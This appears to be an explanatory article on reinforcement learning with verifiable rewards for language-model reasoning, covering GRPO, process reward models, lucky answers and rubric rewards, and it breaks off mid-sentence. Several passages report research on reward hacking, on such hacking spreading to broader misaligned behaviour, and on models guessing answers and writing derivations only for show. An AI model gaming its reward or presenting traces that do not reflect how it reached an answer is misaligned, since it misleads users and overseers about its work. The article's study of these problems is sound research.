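# Rewarding sound reasoning in language models without step-by-step labels

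## Outcome rewards, process labels and lucky answers

Language models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace. Developers improve these traces largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, the attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR replaces the reward model, a second network that scores answers, with a checking function.

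The method became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, without showing it human-written solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and on a small formatting requirement, but not on the reasoning.

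An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by chance gets the same reward as one that derives it. A correct final answer at the end of an unsound trace is a lucky answer, which some papers call a false positive.

### One training step

Training starts from a question with a known answer. The model writes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts. R1-Zero, for example, wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every training step. Rollouts differ because the model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities. The model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over texts, is called the policy. A program then compares each rollout's final answer with the known one and assigns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.

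Next the algorithm has to decide how good each reward is, since a correct answer means less on an easy question than on a hard one. Earlier practice trained another network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how well an attempt would go. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and used the group's own average as the yardstick. The resulting algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

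$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout slightly more probable if the advantage is positive and slightly less probable if it is negative. To keep training stable, it limits how far one update can usefully change a probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. With an outcome reward, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a solution is pushed in the same direction as the rest of it.

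Suppose the question is to simplify 16/64, and the model writes eight rollouts.

| Rollouts | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Crosses out the two sixes | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | Halves correctly to 8/32, 4/16 and 2/8, then slips | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| 6, 7, 8 | Wrong from the first line | various | 0 | −1 |

Four of the eight rollouts are correct, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. The update therefore makes rollout 4's procedure more likely, even though it makes no sense as arithmetic. Rollout 5 was right until its last line, but the update discourages its three good halvings as strongly as it discourages the attempts that never made sense.

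As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the size of these advantages depends on the size of the group and the convention for computing the standard deviation; the other common convention gives ±0.94 here. The mix of right and wrong answers matters more. If only one rollout in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65 and each of the others would have received about −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a lucky answer most strongly on a hard question where every other rollout failed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation because it introduces bias, but dropping it also weakens the signal from rare successes, which may be the most valuable ones when they are genuine.

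A model can recover from one bad update. Crossing out digits fails on almost every other fraction (it turns 12/24 into 1/4), so training on thousands of questions should discourage the habit more than it reinforces it. Flawed habits that often produce correct answers are more worrying. Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, note that flawed traces reach correct answers most easily when the answer is a simple value that a model can guess.

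### What makes a trace sound

Real lucky answers are often less clear-cut than the fraction example. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one from a model trained on final answers. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly finds six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gives the right answer, 12. The calculation is correct, but the sentence that justifies it is false. Whether this counts as bad reasoning or as a garbled account of good reasoning depends on what one wants from a trace.

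A reasoning trace is sound when every step is true to the question and follows from what came before, and the steps together establish the answer. The face-mask trace fails this test. Uesato and colleagues' annotators applied a similar one, looking for the first step that contained false information or had to be undone before a correct solution was possible.

"Reasoning quality" can mean at least four things, and soundness covers only two of them. The first is validity, the absence of wrong steps. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed the criteria in use and found two versions of validity. It usually means that earlier statements support the step in tasks about facts, and that the calculation or inference is correct in mathematics. They count agreement with the question as a separate criterion, groundedness.

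A trace is incomplete if it skips a step, for example by adding 42 to 16 without explaining where the 42 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier classify this as a failure of coherence, but note that the step after the gap can still be valid, since a reader could derive the missing part. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Two groups of researchers who annotated the same collection of science explanations disagreed about whether a trivial remark on parts and wholes was a necessary step.

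Clarity, meaning how easily a reader can follow the text, can vary independently of accuracy. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace and was often hard to read, while its scores kept rising. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, the traces became more readable and performance fell slightly. A signal that responds to tidy prose would have scored the more readable model higher for a reason that has little to do with its mathematics.

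The fourth meaning is dependence, or whether the model's answer comes from the text it wrote. A model could guess the answer from the question and then write a valid derivation to fit it, in which case deleting or altering the derivation would not change the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps need not represent the computation inside the network, where most of the reasoning may happen. The usual word for this property is faithfulness, but Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers more often use that word for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose faithfulness and validity as the two main targets for evaluating reasoning, arguing that final-answer accuracy does little to show how a model got its result.

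### Paying people to mark the steps

The direct way to address lucky answers is to judge the reasoning steps. A process label is a judgement of whether one step is correct, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from these labels to score steps.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of outcome-based and process-based feedback, using grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. Cleaning removed about a fifth of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The two kinds of training led to similar error rates on final answers. The comparison also measured trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. This was 12.4% for a model that began from a handful of worked examples and then trained on final answers alone, even with a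 reward model choosing its best attempt. It was 3.8% for the best method that trained against a PRM.

These percentages come from 200 solutions per model, and the annotators often disagreed. The first model's rate is 2.1% counting only errors that both raters marked, and 22.8% counting errors that either rater marked. For the PRM method, the range is 0.5% to 7.1%. The starting point also affected trace error. A model that first learned to imitate human-written solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7% with the same kind of selection, no worse than with step labels. But imitating human solutions is itself a form of process supervision, because people had to write the steps.

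Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) with a stronger model, harder competition problems and far more labels. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method of reaching it. The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after filtering, and the public dataset is called PRM800K.

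The researchers had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to pick one. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of problems, well ahead of both a reward model trained on final answers and a simple majority vote. Lightman and colleagues attributed the gain to credit assignment, because step labels show where a long solution first goes wrong, while a label on the whole solution shows only that it failed. They used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them, so the result does not show what happens when a model is trained against such a scorer.

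A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the damage from lucky answers. The researchers labelled one set of solutions from a small model in three ways. Their large PRM, replacing human annotators, either marked every step or gave a single verdict on the whole solution, while the third method checked only the final answer. Reward models trained on the step marks did best, and those trained on the PRM's single verdicts did noticeably better than those trained on answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. They add that their problem set arguably exaggerates this weakness of answer checking.

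Collecting the step labels was expensive. Annotators had to pass a 30-question screening test by agreeing with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time, and the team mixed hidden test questions into the work so that it could drop annotators whose quality slipped. In an early version of the task, annotators compared alternative next steps and spent much of their time on long, dull solutions. OpenAI could not afford to repeat the collection to test its design choices, so it used a PRM in place of annotators in the smaller experiment. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls expert step-by-step labelling prohibitively expensive at scale. Labelling new subjects and harder problems also requires annotators who understand them.

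DeepSeek had tried process rewards before R1. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a PRM scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point to the end. In the fraction example, this could let the good halvings in rollout 5 keep credit that the outcome reward takes away. DeepSeek returned to outcome rewards for R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned scorer is open to reward hacking, in which the policy finds text that scores well without being good. Countering this requires retraining the scorer, which takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek granted that PRMs are useful for ranking finished solutions, as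 Lightman and colleagues had successfully used them. It also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would hold the model back from finding better ones.

The third reason is the hardest to overcome because spending more on labels does not remove it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise argues that a PRM brings back, in scoring steps, the opacity and openness to gaming that RLVR had removed from scoring answers. In early 2026, *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) described most RLVR methods as still relying on outcomes alone.

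### Log-probability and worked examples

Researchers have therefore looked for a proxy signal that is easier to obtain than a direct judgement of the reasoning. Some proposals compute step scores automatically from final answers, and others use rubrics or a second model as judge. Many rely on two things that every language model already provides.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for anything longer than a sentence, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the text has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3 nats, the nat being the unit for natural logarithms. A log-probability nearer zero means the model gives the text a higher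 probability, and a rise of one nat makes the text about 2.7 times as probable.

Log-probability alone is a poor guide to quality, because longer texts score lower and so do unusual ones, even when they are correct. Comparing the log-probability of the same text after different contexts is more informative, since the difference shows how much the change in context helped the model predict the text. Lee and Hockenmaier describe measures of this kind, based on how much a reasoning trace raises the probability of the correct answer that follows it.

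The other is in-context learning. A model will often handle a new question better if the prompt first shows another question with a worked solution, called a demonstration, even though the model's weights have not changed. Mei and colleagues build on the idea that a good solution should be a more useful demonstration than a bad one. However, DeepSeek reports that examples in the prompt consistently made R1 worse, and recommends stating the problem directly.

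A proxy that looks sensible before training can also give disappointing results. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on grade-school problems with a reward for each step whose calculation matched the reference solution. Accuracy reached 63.73%, against 53.75% with an outcome reward. Their abstract also credits the step reward with more valid traces, but their figures show the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, 56% of the traces were logically well formed before training, compared with 40% after training on outcome rewards and 22% after training on step rewards alone. The model trained on step rewards alone had started writing far more steps than the problems needed. Mixing in a 10% share of outcome reward raised the figure to 60%. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about process rewards.

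Any cheaper signal must therefore distinguish sound correct solutions from lucky ones without step labels, and still do so after a model has been trained to maximise it.

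## Whether rewarding answers alone improves reasoning

If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, a reward for right answers favours sound reasoning, and developers may need no further signal. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They prove a theorem about GRPO and then use a second language model to check whether training made the reasoning sounder.

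### The theorem

For a single question, let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a sound trace, $\alpha$ the probability that a sound trace ends in the correct answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for an unsound trace. Wen and colleagues call their main assumption, $\alpha > \beta$, the Logic Prior, because they expect a model to have learned enough knowledge and logic from its initial training on text for it to hold. They also assume that the group of rollouts is large and includes both right and wrong answers.

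The proof takes only a few lines. A sound trace earns $\alpha$ on average and an unsound one earns $\beta$, so the average reward is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The average advantages are therefore

$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

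When $\alpha > \beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative, so on average the update makes sound traces more likely. Wen and colleagues conclude that $p$ keeps rising.

Suppose that $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and that the model writes 100 rollouts.

| Trace | Rollouts | Correct answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 | 27 | +1.00 |
| Unsound | 70 | 14 | −0.43 |

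The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Because the reward depends only on the answer, GRPO gives each of the 41 correct rollouts the same advantage, about +1.20. Fourteen of them, about a third, reached the correct answer by luck despite unsound reasoning. The average advantage of unsound traces is negative only because 56 of them gave wrong answers.

If a sound trace is one whose steps establish the answer, then $\alpha$ is close to 1 almost by definition, and the assumption that $\alpha > \beta$ holds on nearly any question. But $\beta$ is an average over every kind of unsound trace, so one kind can be right more often than sound reasoning even when $\alpha > \beta$. If ten of the 70 unsound rollouts share a trick that always produces the right answer to this question, and the other 60 produce four right answers between them, $\beta$ is still 0.2 and the theorem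 still applies. Yet the trick has an average advantage of +1.20, against +1.00 for sound reasoning, so its share of rollouts grows faster.

As the trick spreads, $\beta$ rises. In an idealised calculation, where each kind of trace keeps its success rate and gains or loses share in proportion to its advantage, sound traces grow from 30% to about 64% of the total. By then $\beta$ has reached $\alpha$, and sound traces start losing share to the trick. Wen and colleagues instead expect $\alpha$ to rise and $\beta$ to fall as training weeds out spurious correlations, but their proof does not cover this. They also note that the theorem guarantees nothing about new questions.

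Over a whole training set, the danger is a trick that, unlike crossing out digits in fractions, suits many questions at once.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a matching result for training with a checker that makes mistakes. The outcome depends on the chance that the checker rewards a good rollout minus the chance that it rewards a bad one. Bad rollouts die out if this difference is positive and take over if it is negative. If we treat the answer check as an error-prone test of soundness, the difference is $\alpha - \beta$. The paper's mathematical model has only two kinds of rollout, good and bad, so it cannot represent a trick that is rewarded more often than other bad rollouts.

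### Counting only the sound solutions

Wen and colleagues were responding to a dispute about whether RLVR improves reasoning at all. Yue and colleagues had compared models before and after RLVR using Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the correct answer. The RLVR-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as K grew. Yue and colleagues hypothesised that the original model already contains all the correct reasoning paths and that RLVR only makes them quicker to find.

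Wen and colleagues object that a model given many attempts can easily reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for instance, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer and the trace are both correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) Suppose a model makes $G$ attempts at a question, $C$ of them have the correct answer, and $D$ of those also have a sound trace. Then

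$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}} \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

The fraction in each formula is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $G$ include no success. Both quantities are then averaged over the questions in a benchmark.

The stricter measure rejects correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, such as the untrained model's answer to one AIME 2024 problem. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a given hyperbola, and asks for the largest number that is less than the squared length of one diagonal in every such rhombus. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square, which gives 960 when worked through properly. But it also confused a distance along the diagonal with a coordinate, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

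The researchers mainly compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They used five benchmarks, with K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23 and up to 128 on MATH-500 and Minerva. On ordinary Pass@K, the untrained model caught up, as in the earlier finding. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both AIME sets at every K. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which came out after the untrained model's data cutoff, so the model could not have memorised the solutions.

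The other three benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the trained model differed little from the untrained one, which could already solve the problems soundly given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training problems, which all had whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers.

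The effect of RLVR also depends on the starting model. In a separate test, the researchers compared a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces with a version further trained by RLVR on mathematics. They found no distinct gap on AIME at large K, even with CoT-Pass@K. They suspect that imitation had already given the first model most of what it could gain from answer rewards. In competitive programming, where a guess seldom passes the tests, RLVR did help such models solve more problems at large K.

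All the soundness figures depend on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that judged each trace three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for traces that passed at least one judgment, most of them or all three. Requiring three passes filters out bad traces very effectively if the judge's errors are independent, but the same model can easily miss the same mistake three times. The researchers also checked cases by hand, but these were mainly problems where a few attempts had the right answer and the judge had rejected every trace, so the checks tested the judge's rejections more than its acceptances.

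Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also mean the model learned to write traces in which this judge finds no errors. Sounder reasoning would have that effect, but tidier writing might too. The judge played no part in the reward, however, so training did not directly push the model to fool it.

### What happened during training

To see when in training the improvement appears, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, which took over two weeks on 32 GPUs. Their model reached about 44% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for the original. Accuracy and the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning both rose from the start, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps.

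In their 2025 preprint, Wen and colleagues looked separately at hard questions, those the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts. Average accuracy on these rose faster than the average share of correct answers with sound reasoning. After 400 training steps, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time, but the median share of correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7.

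If nearly every answer to a question is right and 30% of the traces are unsound, then the unsound traces must be reaching the right answer nearly every time. On such questions $\beta$ has risen towards 1, closing the gap that the theorem depends on. Learning also stops when every answer in a group is correct, because the rewards are identical and GRPO has no advantage to learn from. Wen and colleagues concede that answer rewards alone may be unable to remove the remaining flaws. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some of the 30% as unsound.

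*FAPO* (2025) found that lucky answers made up 20% to 40% of correct rollouts across several models. Its researchers used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to detect these answers during training and scored them as failures. The trained models performed significantly better than with ordinary RLVR, although they improved more gradually at first. The researchers infer that lucky answers help a weak model make early progress but later hold it back. This is direct evidence that an extra signal can improve on rewarding answers alone, though here the signal came from a larger model.

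Wen and colleagues also trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate traces from successive stages of the RLVR run. Copies trained on later traces scored higher on AIME, and those trained on the final model's traces nearly matched its single-attempt accuracy. Later traces were better training data even when the judge had marked them as flawed. RLVR evidently improved the traces in a way that the judge's yes-or-no verdicts did not capture, perhaps by making the errors less serious.

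### When a shortcut pays better

Wen and colleagues accept that $\alpha > \beta$ can be false. A model may have learned a bias or a false belief that happens to lead to correct answers, and GRPO would then reinforce it. With $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the average advantage is −0.29 for sound traces and +0.13 for unsound ones. They suspect that this caused R1-Zero's language mixing and poor readability, but they did not test it.

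In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome training systematically favours shortcuts. They distinguish a causal feature $C$, the logical structure needed to derive an answer, from a shortcut feature $S$, a pattern that correlates with correct answers only in the training data. Their theorem's two main assumptions are that $S$ is much easier to learn than $C$, and that on the training data, $C$ gives no further information about the reward $R$ once $S$ is known ($R \perp C \mid S$).

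Under the first assumption, a model that relies on $S$ alone can earn as much reward as one that reasons properly. Chen and colleagues argue that training produces whichever solution is easier to learn, which here is the shortcut of relying on $S$. The resulting internal representation contains no information about $C$ beyond what $S$ supplies. More data of the same kind would not help, since the shortcut works there too. They argue that rewarding individual steps would help, because a shortcut to the answer cannot produce valid steps.

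This theorem assumes a shortcut that sound reasoning can't improve on, whereas Wen and colleagues' theorem assumes that sound reasoning makes a reward more likely. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the training questions, and neither proof can show which it is. Chen and colleagues also define ease of learning for a model that starts from random weights. RLVR starts from a model that may already reason soundly some of the time, which weakens the case that the shortcut is easier to learn.

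The experiment used 472 problems from the MATH benchmark. Another language model rewrote each problem with an altered rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. The table gives accuracy before and after the change.

| Model | Outcome supervision | Step-level supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% → 38.1% | 69.9% → 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% → 43.6% | 81.1% → 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% → 22.0% | 47.8% → 36.8% |

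Models with outcome supervision often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one. The advantage of step-level supervision is large and holds for all three models. But the comparison did not include an untrained model, so it does not show that outcome training caused this error. Language models learn the usual order of operations before reinforcement learning, and outcome rewards may not have changed that habit. Chen and colleagues describe the task as artificial and note that real shortcuts are often subtler.

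Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, support the optimistic theory but also report an experiment that complicates it. They show that under an outcome reward, the proper credit for a token is how much it changes the probability of eventual success. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but over many rollouts its average update matches this token-by-token credit, apart from a scale factor. Steps that narrow down the answer efficiently therefore receive more credit. However, a false step can also raise the chance of success. In the rhombus solution, the slip that turned 960 into 480 would receive a large positive credit.

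Pang and Wang used outcome rewards to train a 7B model to find two inputs that a given function would turn into a given string of digits. The model learned a sound method, which was to work backwards through the function. On problems like those in training, it used this method in 85% of its traces and was about 90% accurate. On three of four harder sets, it used the method in less than half of its traces and tended to try whole strings by brute force instead. Accuracy fell to 6% when the function changed the length of the string.

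Pang and Wang still rewarded only answers but mixed in an equal number of problems with exactly one solution. With this change, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets and solved far more of the problems in them.

### Errors with a pattern

The imaginary trick in the worked example was harmful because it reliably succeeded, even though unsound traces as a whole rarely did. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where they used deliberately faulty checkers to train small models to add and subtract decimals. Random checker mistakes slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Checkers that accepted any response containing a chosen word did more harm. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level, and when it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned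 to write imitation code followed by an invented output. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

Those checkers rewarded wrong answers, which is worse than rewarding answers that were right by luck, and their faults were easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers naturally occurring gaps in tests for computer programs. Its results fit the more hopeful theory, because faulty programs that passed the tests did not become more common overall during training. In one run, however, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on particular tasks.

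In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) examine the large advantage that GRPO gives to rare correct answers, though they do not directly address Wen and colleagues' theorem. On a four-option question, such an answer may well be luck, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The paper also classes 56% of about 7,400 MATH training problems as having answers from a limited set, such as small whole numbers. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems.

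Guessing is harder than that suggests. A random guess of the right type would succeed on only about 1.5% of the problems overall, by their own estimates for each type of answer. Blind guessing is a serious concern for multiple-choice questions but a minor one for most open-ended mathematics, where lucky answers are more likely to come from flawed derivations.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout the same positive advantage, however rare correct answers are in its group. On a 0.5B model, it raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks to 36.6%, from 34.2% with GRPO. Accuracy rose sharply on some multiple-choice tests but fell three points on MATH-500. On a 3B model, the average gain was about one point. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not score the soundness of the traces. SignBalance limits how strongly training can reinforce lucky answers,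 but it still rewards them as much as soundly reasoned ones.

Better answers may not reflect a deeper change in the model either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that outcome rewards do not ensure that a model uses the reasoning it writes, so even sound written reasoning may have little effect on the answer.

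### Whether the harm spreads

The most direct problem with reinforcing a shortcut is that the model learns a method that fails on other questions. Research on reward hacking raises a more serious worry. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained on examples of harmless, low-stakes hacks later found new hacks in other settings. In some cases they also showed broader misaligned behaviour, acting in ways their developers did not intend.

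*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating spread in a similar way from a toy programming task to more realistic ones. Some models learned to exploit the flawed reward unprompted during RLVR, and this was much more likely when the examples they had earlier been trained to imitate contained even a trace of cheating.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to lucky answers in mathematics. A program that games its tests does not do its job, so rewarding it is a mistake. A lucky answer is correct, and the model may have reached it without trying to exploit the checker. For example, assuming that a rhombus is a square is an ordinary error, and rewarding it does not obviously teach the model to cheat. A habit of guessing the answer and then writing a derivation to fit would be closer to reward hacking, because the derivation would be only for show. *Countdown-Code* notes that researchers have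 yet to study reward hacking that arises naturally in mathematical training.

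## Correct answers from unsound solutions, and rewards from rubrics and rule checks

A reward can withhold credit from lucky answers only if a grader can recognise them, so it helps to know what they look like. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the lucky answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had trained on final answers alone. They collected four solutions to each of 170 questions from AIME 2024 and three other mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, then four annotators with advanced training in mathematics checked the solutions and refined the list.

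| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, though x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for every n | 21 |
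| Miracle Steps | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The most common kind of unsound solution, an incomplete one, is also one of the mildest. For example, a solution might divide by x without ruling out zero, but a reader could fill that gap in one line. A reader can't repair a solution with a Miracle Step this way, because the text contains no route to the answer.

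### Whether the model already had the answer

Mang and colleagues suspected that in a Miracle Step the model recalls the answer instead of deriving it. To test this, they made the model give a final answer with no reasoning and searched for its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of lucky answers.

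The model clearly has some information about these answers before it reasons, since 64 random guesses would hit an AIME answer only about 6% of the time. But it may not have memorised them. For a question whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like an estimate than a memory. The annotators also found only 21 Miracle Step solutions, so if the test used the same ones, the gap between 83% and 63% is only about four problems. Mang and colleagues call memorisation a likely contributor but describe the evidence as correlational. Questions newer than the model's training data would make a cleaner test.

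For training, the distinction matters little, since an outcome reward reinforces memory and good guesses alike.

### How often stronger models do this

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025 and collected one solution per question from each model. Annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

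The researchers chose questions that are prone to lucky answers, so these rates do not apply to questions in general. For each of the 32 questions, the small model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but always through unsound reasoning. The standard for soundness was also strict. In one geometry question, all four models overlooked some possible orders of four points on a line, and in an algebra question GPT-5 ignored the case of a zero denominator. o4-mini writes such short solutions that the annotators could not always tell whether a missing step was sound.

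Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions that newer models gave to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted what they call solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer by searching, guessing or recalling when the problem calls for a derivation. Among correct answers, the rate was 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% for Kimi K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. It was 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. Ren and colleagues flagged only 2.2% of all solutions to easy textbook problems, but 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

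Hacking in this sense is broader than unsound reasoning. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested numbers near 200,162 and multiplied sequences of primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer, and the solution is sound by the definition used here.

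The detector, a panel of three language models, adds more uncertainty. It missed 39% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their hack rates are lower bounds, which makes sense when hacks are common. But if only one solution in ten were a hack, a panel with those error rates would flag about 21% of solutions. The panel flagged almost nothing on easy problems, so false alarms must be much rarer there, but the hack rates for the best models could still be too high or too low.

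A study that defined errors more narrowly found far fewer serious failures. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They looked for the first false statement in each solution and did not count a missing proof as an error. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the error did not undermine the conclusion, for example because the model later corrected it or because it was in a side remark. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model correctly answered that muting a violin's bridge lowers a frequency, but argued only about the amplitude.

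Together, these results suggest that the strongest models of 2026 more often reach the correct answer to a hard problem without showing why it must be right than through errors that cancel out, which seldom happens. A grader that only looks for false statements will not catch the missing justification.

### A marking scheme for each problem

Mang and colleagues' remedy was a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, following instructions based on the six kinds of error. Each rubric had to accept any valid method, and every criterion had to describe something a grader could find in the text. The sample rubric is for a proof that four given points form a square. It gives one point for choosing a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties, and three for drawing the conclusion properly. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal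 cannot get full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus without right angles.

The researchers then trained a 4B model to do the marking. Gemini scored sample solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10, and the smaller model learned to reproduce its analyses and scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

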